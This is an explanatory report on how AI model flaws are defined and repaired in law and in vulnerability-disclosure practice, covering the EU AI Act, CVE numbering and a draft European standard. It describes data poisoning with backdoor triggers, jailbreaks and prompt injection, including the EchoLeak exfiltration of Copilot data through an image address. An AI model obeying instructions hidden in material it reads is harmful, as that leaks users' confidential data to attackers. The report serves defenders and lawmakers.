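# Flaws and security vulnerabilities in AI models: how laws define them and require their repair

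## AI models, their safeguards and how software vulnerabilities are normally handled

A flaw in an AI model is a condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a safety, security or other use policy, whether or not anyone is attacking the model. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent after enough coaxing has a flaw, and so does one that gives dangerous advice to a user who asked in good faith. Lawmakers have begun to require companies to find, report and repair flaws in their models, as carmakers have long had to do with defects in their cars. The rules are new and uneven. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, mentions "model flaws" without defining them, and most reporting duties apply only after harm has happened. Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security, where firms have spent decades working out what to do when an outsider finds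 a vulnerability in their product.

### From training data to product

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as summarising text, writing code or answering questions about an image. It is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and nobody sets them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes how an algorithm adjusts the connections during training when the network makes mistakes on its examples, to improve its performance. The trained weights hold the model's abilities, and there is no separate list of rules for an engineer to correct.

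Developers build an AI model in stages. They first collect data, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they shape how the model behaves by training it further on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, in which they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, happens mostly at this stage.

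Most people cannot use an AI model on its own, so developers combine it with other components into an AI system. The distinction matters in law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name is the provider. A company that builds its own system on somebody else's model is a downstream provider.

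Providers also choose how to release the model. Some keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. A provider can change a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the safeguards of open-weight models are also easier to remove.

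### Where a flaw can sit

Suppose a small software firm sells an assistant to doctors' practices. The assistant reads patients' emails, looks up their records, and drafts or sends replies. The firm built it on a general-purpose model from a large AI company, which makes the firm the downstream provider.

Every layer of this product can have flaws. The training data may contain web pages with an outdated dose for a common drug. The weights may make the model tend to state guesses as fact, even where the data were accurate. The instructions, a text that the firm places before every conversation, may forbid the assistant to quote doses by email but fail to mention attachments. A safety classifier, a separate AI filter that blocks requests and outputs it judges harmful, may work well in English but miss the same request in Polish. The tools may be more powerful than the job requires, for instance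 if the assistant can send email without a person's approval. The surrounding code is ordinary software, and a bug in it might show a patient somebody else's record.

Who can repair a flaw depends largely on which layer it is in. The firm can rewrite its instructions or remove the email tool in an afternoon, but it usually can't retrain the model.

Safeguards, meaning any measures that keep a model from harmful behaviour, operate in several of these layers. Refusal training changes the weights, while filters, access limits and monitoring work from outside. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that providers of general-purpose models can follow to meet the AI Act, calls for a mixture. Its measures include filtering, refusal training, continuous monitoring, phased access and safeguards on the tools that a model can use downstream, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview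 of the Code of Practice* (2025). Safeguards are combined because each one can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that attacks have become harder, but that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

### The main kinds of flaw

Slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit technology investor for the US intelligence agencies, divide AI failures into intentional ones, such as data poisoning and backdoors, and unintentional ones, such as discrimination and user error. The division is crude but useful, because computer security law developed in response to attackers and applies less readily to failures that don't involve one.

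Poisoning happens before a model reaches its users. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material where developers will collect training data. For example, the attacker might publish a few hundred web pages that pair an invented phrase with a command, so that the trained model misbehaves whenever the phrase appears. This hidden trigger is called a backdoor. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model's weights directly and may then upload the altered copy to a sharing site under a familiar name.

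An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make a model misread it, often in a way a person would hardly notice. The standard example is a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which an image model classifies as a speed limit sign.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection both work through words, and people often confuse them. A jailbreak is an attack by the user, who might respond to a model's refusal to give weapon instructions by asking for them again as a scene from a novel. In prompt injection, someone else targets the user by hiding instructions in a web page, document or email, and the model follows them when it reads that material on the user's behalf. Prompt injection is more dangerous with agents, which are AI systems that can act on their own with tools such as a browser or an inbox, because a hijacked agent can misuse those tools as well as write bad text.

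Models can also leak their training data. A user who types the opening words of an obscure web page may get back the rest of it, including a private person's telephone number. In-Q-Tel's list includes a subtler kind of leak called membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, learning that someone's record was included could be enough to reveal a diagnosis.

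AI models can also cause harm without an attacker. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, name bad mental health advice as a harm that general-purpose systems already cause. In such a case, the user gets dangerous advice in response to an honest question. Since nobody has broken into the system, a security team may reasonably reply that the problem isn't its responsibility.

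### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, near miss, incident

These five words overlap in everyday use, and specialists don't agree on their meanings either. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common form for reporting AI flaws. It uses "flaw" as the broadest term, covering problems with or without malicious intent, whether or not they have caused harm yet. Its table defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident; safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second. For legal purposes, it helps to keep "vulnerability" for a flaw that someone can exploit on purpose.

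The doctors' assistant can illustrate all five. An email that looks like a patient's contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the last ten messages in the inbox to an outside address.

The model's tendency to follow instructions that it finds in incoming mail is a flaw, even if no such email ever arrives. It is also a vulnerability, because an attacker can use it deliberately. If the assistant dropped the word "not" from its summary of a doctor's letter, that would be a flaw but not a vulnerability. The hazard is the combination of the flaw, an inbox full of medical letters, and a tool that sends mail without asking anyone. It is a near miss if the assistant prepares the forwarded messages but a receptionist happens to stop them, and an incident if the letters go out.

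The AI Act reserves the term "serious incident" for events in which an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to one of a listed set of grave harms. Near misses usually fall outside such lists, although people can learn as much about a flaw from a near miss as from an incident. Under the Code of Practice, near misses and serious incidents are both among the events that can oblige a provider to review its safety framework early, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

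### How software firms handle a vulnerability

Vulnerabilities in ordinary software are handled through a settled routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, by CERT/CC, a long-established coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the routine into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

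Suppose the same doctors' practice uses booking software, and a security researcher notices that changing one digit in the web address opens a stranger's appointment. She tells the supplier privately. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is the current official advice on what should happen next. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the National Security Agency and with Japanese, Dutch and British bodies. The supplier should already have published a policy that explains what researchers may test and how to report problems, and that offers "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action over research done in good faith. The supplier should then acknowledge the report within a fixed time, such as two to three business days, and check whether the problem is real and how serious it is. Its staff should write a fix,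 let the researcher confirm that it works, and search the product for similar errors.

Until the fix is ready, both sides normally keep the vulnerability secret, an arrangement called an embargo. CISA warns against long embargoes because criminals may find the same vulnerability independently. It also discourages "silent fixes", in which a supplier repairs a vulnerability without mentioning it in the release notes. Customers are far less likely to install an update if they don't know it fixes a vulnerability.

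When a vulnerability is published, it normally gets a catalogue number. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme is a voluntary international effort that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own identifier, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. The programme does not repair vulnerabilities. Several kinds of organisation can assign the numbers, and many of them are suppliers that number vulnerabilities in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the organisation with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, the first chance to assign a number. If the vulnerability is already public and that organisation declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a higher-level body must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another organisation assign the number. Once an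 organisation has disclosed a number, it has 72 hours to publish the full record. A vulnerability should get a number whether or not a fix exists, and products that share the same vulnerable code share one number.

Under the CVE Program's rules, an organisation may not grant or refuse a number solely because the technology is artificial intelligence. Bypassing "inherently imperfect" detection does not normally count as a vulnerability, and that phrase could describe many safety classifiers. The programme's definition of a vulnerability also depends on the breach of an explicit or implicit *security* policy. Longpre and colleagues define "flaw" in very similar words but include safety and other undesirable effects, so the chatbot that gave bad mental health advice has a flaw under their definition but not a vulnerability under the CVE Program's.

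The record usually also includes a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is owned by FIRST, a US non-profit. In the two latest versions of CVSS, scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or higher critical. The basic score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the vulnerability with how badly an attack would damage confidentiality, integrity (nobody has tampered with the data) and availability (the service still runs).

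The booking bug's score is simple to calculate under version 3.1, which is still widely used. An attacker can reach the bug over the internet, without special conditions, an account or help from a user. The formula assigns a number to each of these four facts and multiplies them together with 8.22, giving 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. The bug exposes confidential data but doesn't change or disable anything, which adds 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6. The total rounds up to 7.5, which is rated high. If the attacker could also rewrite and delete appointments, the score would be 9.8.

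The 7.5 score stays the same regardless of how many practices run the software or whether anyone is attacking it. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." Later versions of a score can account for threats and local circumstances, but only if somebody supplies that information.

The growing number of reported vulnerabilities is now straining this routine. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November, against 48,150 in the whole of 2025 by another tracker's count. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. Only about 1.4 per cent of the vulnerabilities are actually exploited, a share that has stayed stable. In April, before most of this year's entries had arrived,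 NIST (2026) stopped analysing every entry. It now adds details first to those that meet its priority criteria, and no longer routinely calculates its own severity score where the submitting organisation has supplied one.

Publication doesn't complete the repair, because customers still have to install the patch. Until they do, an attacker can look for the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's threat researchers found hackers are getting better at using AI to do this. Even so, a software repair can be completed, because there is a faulty piece of code, a corrected version and a way to check who has installed it, whereas AI models often have none of these.

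### What a provider faces once it knows of a flaw

For an AI model, the work runs roughly in the following order, though the steps overlap and a reporting deadline can pass well before a repair exists.

1. The provider decides whether the behaviour is a flaw at all under the laws that apply to it.
2. It works out whose flaw it is: its own, a downstream provider's, or both.
3. It takes in what outsiders have reported and grades how severe the flaw is.
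4. It notifies the authorities where it must, in Europe, the United States or China, each with its own triggers and deadlines.
5. It repairs the model or the system around it, and tests whether the repair holds.
6. It may have to comply with a government order to restrict, repair or withdraw the model.
7. If the flaw makes a product unsafe or injures someone, it may face a recall or a claim for damages under product law.

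## How a model flaw differs from an ordinary software defect

In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found a way to steal a company's confidential files by emailing one of its employees. The attack, which *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs, targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail and documents. The email contained instructions worded as an ordinary business request. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files, and the model followed the email's instructions. It wrote confidential details into the web address of an image, and the chat window sent them to the attacker when it tried to load the image, without the employee clicking on anything.

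Microsoft's safeguards against this each had a gap. A classifier for injected instructions missed the polite wording. A filter removed outside links written in one format but not in another. The list of approved websites included a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from anywhere. The last two are ordinary software errors. The model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email is harder to classify.

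Microsoft fixed the Copilot vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711. There was no evidence that any criminal had used it. The changes that Reddy and Gujral describe mostly limit the outside material Copilot takes in. They keep some dangerous text away from the model but don't give it a reliable way to distinguish a stranger's request from its user's.

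### No faulty line of code

In the doctors' booking software, a programmer can find the code that failed to check who was asking, add the check, and show anyone the change.

A model has no equivalent of the missing check. The same weights that make it follow its user's instructions also make it follow instructions in a stranger's email. The US non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the types of error that lead to vulnerabilities. Its entry on prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, traces the problem to the design of language models, which treat all instructions as legitimate and therefore often cannot tell which are malicious.

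The AI Act's phrase "model flaws" is difficult to apply. It appears in Article 15, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those that decide on university admissions, in a list that also includes data poisoning and adversarial inputs. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a flaw in software often means a bug, or a mistake in the code. But the listed attacks exploit normal properties of a model that is working properly. If a "model flaw" had to be a coding error, a provider could answer most complaints about its weights by truthfully saying that the code had no error. If the phrase instead covered every exploitable property, every model would be flawed at release. On either reading, regulators who want a repair will have to describe the behaviour that should stop, because they can't identify the part that needs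 correcting.

### No complete specification

Engineers usually call a program defective when it departs from its specification, the description of what it should do. A clinic's booking software, for example, should show patients only their own appointments. Nobody can write such a description for everything a general-purpose model does, since people will ask it questions its developers never thought of.

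Suppose a patient asks the doctors' assistant how much paracetamol is safe, and it replies that the limit is eight 500-milligram tablets a day. That limit is right for most adults but could be dangerous for someone with severe liver disease. Whether the answer is a flaw depends on what was in the patient's record and whether the assistant should discuss doses at all.

Developers therefore use policies to define flaws. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection from the CWE, includes the failure to check that a generative model's outputs fit the "intended security, content, or privacy policy". The company that makes the product usually writes that policy. Under its own policy, a company that promises little has fewer flaws than a stricter competitor with an equally good model, so a law that measured providers only against their own policies would reward vagueness. Legislators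 can set an outside standard instead, such as a list of harms to prevent, but they then have to decide what a model should refuse.

### A flaw has a rate

A model may give different answers to the same prompt. It calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the system around it normally picks one partly at random. A flaw can therefore appear in one run and not in the next.

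If hidden instructions succeed against the doctors' assistant once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries 20 times has only about a 2 per cent chance of seeing them succeed (1 − 0.999²⁰). If the assistant reads 100,000 emails containing hidden instructions across all its customers, it will obey about 100 of them.

MITRE advises developers to run the same test several times, and to test again whenever they change the model or update its weights. One CWE entry covers products whose model settings produce an "unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs", but it doesn't specify what rate is unacceptable. According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), a basic difference from traditional software is that a reported problem in a model must meet a threshold of statistical validity. A screenshot of one bad answer proves that the behaviour is possible, but doesn't show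 how often it happens.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, but Nolte and colleagues found that the Act neither defines the word nor explains how to measure it. They suggest it could mean low variance over time, though they note that some variation is unavoidable. Without an agreed threshold, a provider and a regulator can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the model has a flaw.

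### No practical proof of absence

Testing can show that a failure is rare, but not that it never happens. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that an attack succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Even then, the result only covers prompts like those in the test, and attackers look for different ones. They can also keep trying, and at a success rate of 1 per cent, 300 independent attempts give them a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

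Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. MITRE warns that developers can't confirm they have removed a dangerous behaviour without thorough testing and continuous monitoring.

Better filters would help, but there may be a limit to what they can do even in principle. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from innocent ones. The proof assumes that the filter has less computing power than the model and that certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve, as much of internet security also assumes. Roughly, the attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve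 and the filter doesn't. A second result identifies a natural setting in which filtering the model's outputs would also take an impractical amount of computation.

These results show that such models exist, but not that any particular commercial model is one of them. The first result may not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, though running one might double the computation needed for each answer. The theorems also can't be used to predict how often real attackers will get past the filters that companies use today. But they do rule out a general guarantee based on outside filters that use much less computation than the model, so providers couldn't promise such a guarantee even if a law required it.

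The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems allow some risk to remain, provided that the level is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues read the Act's cybersecurity duty the same way, because nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to each defence. A provider may therefore know of a flaw, fail to remove it completely and still comply. Any dispute is then about whether the provider did enough.

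### Flaws that transfer between companies

A bug in one company's booking software usually doesn't affect a competitor that wrote its own code, but a jailbreak that works on one company's model has a fair chance of working on another's. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites the prevalence of jailbreaks and other flaws that transfer between providers' systems as a reason to build shared channels for flaw reports. Jailbreaks probably transfer because companies train similar networks on much of the same internet text, then use similar methods to teach them to refuse.

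However, attacks that work on one model don't always work on others. The security company FireTail tested several chatbots with instructions written in characters that models can read but people can't see. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok were susceptible, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. Susceptibility can also vary within a single product. Amazon's coding service Kiro lets agents run on different models, and one attack on it works with specific models, such as DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5 and Qwen3-coder-next, according to a vulnerability record reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. Amazon fixed the problem centrally in autumn 2026.

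The usual disclosure process works poorly when the same attack succeeds against several models. Shared CVE numbers depend on shared code, and two models vulnerable to the same prompt may have none in common. Ordering one provider to repair its model also does nothing about the others unless someone passes on the report. Regulators can still learn from an attack that works on only some models. If three of six chatbots resist it, the makers of the other three will find it hard to argue that no defence is possible.

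### One ability for defenders and attackers

If booking software lets users browse strangers' appointments, developers can fix the flaw without removing anything users legitimately need. But removing a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities would also hinder the people who repair them, because they start with the same search as the people who exploit them.

Mozilla reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 271 vulnerabilities in a recent release of its Firefox browser, according to Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*. Attackers use these abilities too. Cybersecurity Dive's *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* describes an attacker, tracked by the security firm CrowdStrike, who gave hacking tasks to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, using more than 800 ready-made "skills" collected mostly from public repositories.

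Anthropic offers the same underlying model as two products. Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went at first to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The same answer can therefore be a safeguard failure in Fable 5 and what the user wanted in Mythos 5.

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government responded with export controls on both models. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, replied that this was routine defensive work and that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but admitted that the classifier would flag harmless coding requests more often.

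When a flaw is an ability that attackers can misuse, a legal duty to remove it can also deprive defenders of that ability. The wording of a request often doesn't reveal who is asking or why. Regulators have to judge who should have access to the ability, and how many legitimate requests are worth blocking to stop one attack.

### Which behaviours receive a CVE number

The Copilot leak's record in the CVE catalogue looks much like any other. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces the record in full, names Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product but not the model inside it. Customers have no version number to check, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft gave the vulnerability a critical severity score of 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, with the same ratings that the booking bug would receive. Microsoft's score is higher because,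 unlike the database's analysts, it judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and slightly affect the integrity of data.

Even the type of error was uncertain. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, still listed it as command injection in August 2025. The current record uses a broader class of injection, an old category for input that a later component wrongly treats as a command. The CWE had included a separate entry for prompt injection since November 2024, but MITRE cautions that jailbreaks and third-party instructions that the product should not have trusted may belong under other entries.

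*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) objected that CVE and CWE were built for static flaws in code and didn't account for vulnerabilities that emerge from a model's behaviour. This is less true now that MITRE regards a weakness as insecure behaviour, whether the cause is design, code, configuration or data. In April 2026, MITRE added a selection of weaknesses for AI products, which contains 17 of CWE's 944 entries. Only four are specific to AI: mishandling of altered inputs, failure to check a model's outputs, prompt injection, and settings that cause too many errors. MITRE admits that attacks on AI are still difficult to separate from the underlying weaknesses.

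Vulnerability disclosure works best when the supplier can issue a corrected version. In October 2026, GitLab, a platform for software developers, disclosed a prompt injection vulnerability and listed the affected versions, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. Customers can check their installed version against the list and update, as they would for any other bug.

Vendors often decline to treat similar behaviour as a vulnerability. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a coding assistant that could take instructions from a file's name. The vendor replied that this was not a security issue because an existing feature, Workspace Trust, should deal with it. The same kind of flaw in a competing product, Windsurf, did receive a number, CVE-2025-36730, which appears in the online listing *CWE 1427*.

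Google refused to repair Gemini's susceptibility to attacks that use invisible text. It regarded such attacks as social engineering, which works by deceiving people, and placed the responsibility on users, according to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*. This is hard on users, who can't see the text.

TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes another data leak from Copilot, to which Microsoft assigned the number CVE-2026-24301. But according to TecnetOne, Microsoft dismissed four issues that the engineer John Russell reported in Copilot, including prompt injection that exposed the product's hidden instructions. Microsoft may be distinguishing between attacks that expose customers' data and those that reveal only how the product works.

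OpenAI's (2025) policy is not to give CVE numbers to jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) or bypasses of its content policies, though it invites people to report them through other channels. It also generally gives none to problems on its own servers, so a leak like Copilot's might not have received a number if it had happened in ChatGPT.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the most developed defence of not assigning CVE numbers to models. NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers exist to track separate, fixable weaknesses, and that a number meaning only "this model can be jailbroken" would apply to every model and give customers nothing to do. It compares a model to a database that runs a malicious query, where the fault lies with the application that passed the query on. It makes an exception for deliberately poisoned weights,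 because a particular file then contains a backdoor that others can reproduce and track. The CVE Program's AI working group partly shares this view. It told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

NVIDIA is right that a CVE number should help someone act, but models differ from databases in a way that weakens the comparison. A programmer can mark exactly which part of a database query is data, and the database will not run that part as a command. Reddy and Gujral note that no comparable check works reliably on prompts, because natural language has no fixed structure to enforce. The Kiro record also shows that customers may need to know which model is behind a product. For lawmakers, the larger difficulty is that suppliers often decide which of their own faults enter the CVE catalogue. A reporting duty that depended on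 CVE numbers would miss most harmful model behaviour.

### How much of this is new

Much of this is also true of old software. The designers of internet email gave it no reliable way to check who had sent a message, so anyone could write in somebody else's name. Programs that delivered forged messages were following the standard. Companies have been adding sender checks and spam filters ever since, but fraudulent mail still gets through.

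Many ordinary vulnerabilities also go unrepaired. At a July forum, one speaker argued that perfect remediation is not realistic, and another described AI tools that find vulnerabilities in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign a CVE number (CVE Program, 2026). MITRE observes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. Of the 17 entries in its AI selection, 13 are of this sort, such as a missing permission check.

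Most differences between model flaws and ordinary software defects are differences of degree. Few commercial programs have a complete specification. Some software bugs also occur only some of the time, when two processes happen to collide. A faulty library can put the same vulnerability into thousands of products, and password-cracking tools serve both security testers and thieves. These problems are usually worse in models, but lawmakers can adapt the rules they wrote for software.

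Two differences look more like differences of kind. First, with present methods, nobody can generally read a model's weights and find the faulty part, whereas anyone can find the mistake in email's published standard. Second, a programmer can usually show that a particular bug is gone, even though nobody can show that a large program has no bugs. With the check in place, the booking software refuses every request for a stranger's appointment, whatever digits the request contains. A provider that has repaired a jailbreak can only report how often the model resisted the prompts its testers tried, so a regulator who accepts the repair is relying on an estimate.

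## Deciding whether a behaviour is a flaw: the legal definitions

Someone has to decide that a behaviour is a flaw before anyone can test a repair. Lawmakers and researchers in Europe and the United States have produced at least four definitions, and the same behaviour can be a flaw under one but not under another. The AI Act refers to "model flaws", but the phrase does little to establish which behaviours count.

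### Two words at the end of Article 15(5)

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, on cybersecurity, requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks "or model flaws". Every item except model flaws involves an attacker.

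Lawyers can read this broadly, as requiring a provider to find and resolve flaws whether or not anybody tries to exploit them, or narrowly, as covering only attacks that exploit flaws. The choice matters little for a weakness such as the doctors' assistant's readiness to obey a stranger's email, because preventing the attack usually means finding the weakness first. It matters more for the wrong paracetamol dose, which can occur without an attacker.

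Writing on compliance includes examples of both the wide and the narrow reading. A checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes the question of whether a company has "identified and addressed model flaws such as inherent design vulnerabilities", which fits the wide reading. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which turns the Act's requirements into a list of risks, has an entry for "exploitation of model flaws", which fits the narrow one.

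The surrounding text favours the narrow reading. Paragraph 5 opens by requiring resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Recital 76 of the EU AI Act, one of the non-binding explanations that precede the articles, refers to "malicious third parties". It also covers attacks on an AI system's underlying computer infrastructure, but doesn't mention model flaws. Paragraph 4 deals with accidents separately, requiring high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Nolte and colleagues think this wording makes the paragraph 4 duty stricter, perhaps because providers have more control over their own mistakes than over attackers.

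Someone who jailbreaks a model probably counts as an "unauthorised third party", because the provider authorised customers to use the system but not to disable its safeguards. Nolte and colleagues also treat jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter. The phrase is still an awkward fit, because the person is often a paying customer with a valid account, and a provider could argue that such a customer is neither unauthorised nor a third party.

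They propose defining "model flaws" as flaws that let somebody exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This definition includes properties of a model that is working normally and excludes bugs that nobody can exploit. It is somewhat circular, because the Act lists model flaws among the AI-specific vulnerabilities.

Their test for "AI-specific" is more useful. A vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear when the model was replaced with a program that follows rules written by people. A program that sorts mail by keyword wouldn't obey instructions hidden in a patient's email, so the assistant's vulnerability is AI-specific. The bug in the booking software would remain, so it is not. The Copilot leak is harder to classify, because the gap in Microsoft's link filter would remain, but the attacker would have no model to manipulate into using it.

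Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), takes a broader view in its non-binding guide for companies. It divides the flaws that attackers exploit into defects in the model, such as those caused by biased training data or poor settings, and defects in how a company has built the model into its software. One example is a camera system that records when employees arrive at work. Someone wearing a T-shirt with a specially designed pattern could make the system mistake them for a colleague. AESIA recommends that providers list the known defects of the type of model they choose and document what they have done about each.

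AESIA's reading stretches the word "model", since a badly configured database connection isn't part of the weights. But it has the practical advantage that a provider can't avoid the duty by showing that only the model's integration was faulty.

### Why Article 15 does not reach general-purpose models

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, which are mostly safety-related products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed uses, such as hiring and education. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, written when the Act was still a proposal, explains that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". The article's cybersecurity requirement therefore applies to the whole system.

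It also doesn't apply yet. In 2026, the EU postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The doctors' assistant probably falls outside the rules as long as it only handles correspondence. If the firm sold it for deciding which emergency patients to treat first, it would be high-risk.

The largest general-purpose models come under Article 55(1)(d) instead, which requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. The requirement does not apply to smaller general-purpose models.

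Article 55(1)(d), which applies to the largest models, doesn't mention flaws. Recital 115, which explains it, refers to leaks and theft of the model, cyberattacks and "circumvention of safety measures", which Nolte and colleagues equate with jailbreaking. For high-risk systems, by contrast, the Act mentions flaws but not jailbreaks.

A larger gap concerns accidents. Nolte and colleagues found no counterpart to the robustness duty of Article 15(4) for general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk. The provider of a high-risk medical system that gives a wrong dose may have breached Article 15(4), but no equivalent rule applies when a general-purpose model gives the same answer. Providers of models with systemic risk must still assess and reduce those risks. Nolte and colleagues suspect that political bargaining explains the omission, since the first draft of the Act didn't deal with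 general-purpose models.

The required level of protection is also vague. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity for high-risk systems and an "adequate" one for the largest models. The difference may mean nothing, because the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use a single word for both, although "adequate" sounds lower in English. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) objects that "appropriate" is weaker than the "state of the art" standard in other EU security laws. Another article of the AI Act somewhat weakens this objection, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to take the state of the art into account.

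### The definition in the draft standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are trying to fill the gap with a technical standard for Article 15(5). Following it would be voluntary, but if the Commission accepts a standard, authorities presume that companies following it comply with the matching part of the Act. Its definitions can therefore matter almost as much as the law's. Their draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), was open for public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026, and publication is due in January 2027.

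CEN-CENELEC define a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that "is exploited" to undermine the AI system's security, reliability or intended behaviour. According to a note to the definition, flaws can arise from "insufficient constraints on model behaviour", so a flaw doesn't have to be a coding error. Weak refusal training, for example, could be a flaw. The definition partly answers Nolte and colleagues, who asked for a clearer one.

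Taken literally, the words "is exploited" mean that a weakness becomes a flaw only when somebody uses it. A provider that knew of an unused weakness could therefore argue that it didn't yet have a flaw to resolve. This reading contradicts a second note: "Model flaws exist independently of external attacks." Changing the words to "can be exploited", which the draft uses a few entries later to define an operational vulnerability, would remove the contradiction.

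The definition also covers more than the model itself, because CEN-CENELEC include system prompts and integration settings in "configuration". If the firm behind the doctors' assistant forbade it to quote doses in emails but forgot to mention attachments, the firm could create a model flaw without changing the weights. The definition does not mention training data, although AESIA lists it as a main source of defects. A provider might classify bad data as a design weakness, but it would be simpler for the standard to mention training data.

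The draft has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling model flaws, so it seems to adopt the wide reading of Article 15(5). It defines "control" as limiting the consequences of an attack over time, which a provider may be able to do even if it cannot remove the flaw. For example, the doctors' firm could require a person to approve every outgoing email. If a measure isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may also use another one instead, as long as it justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

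### Four definitions and the case for each

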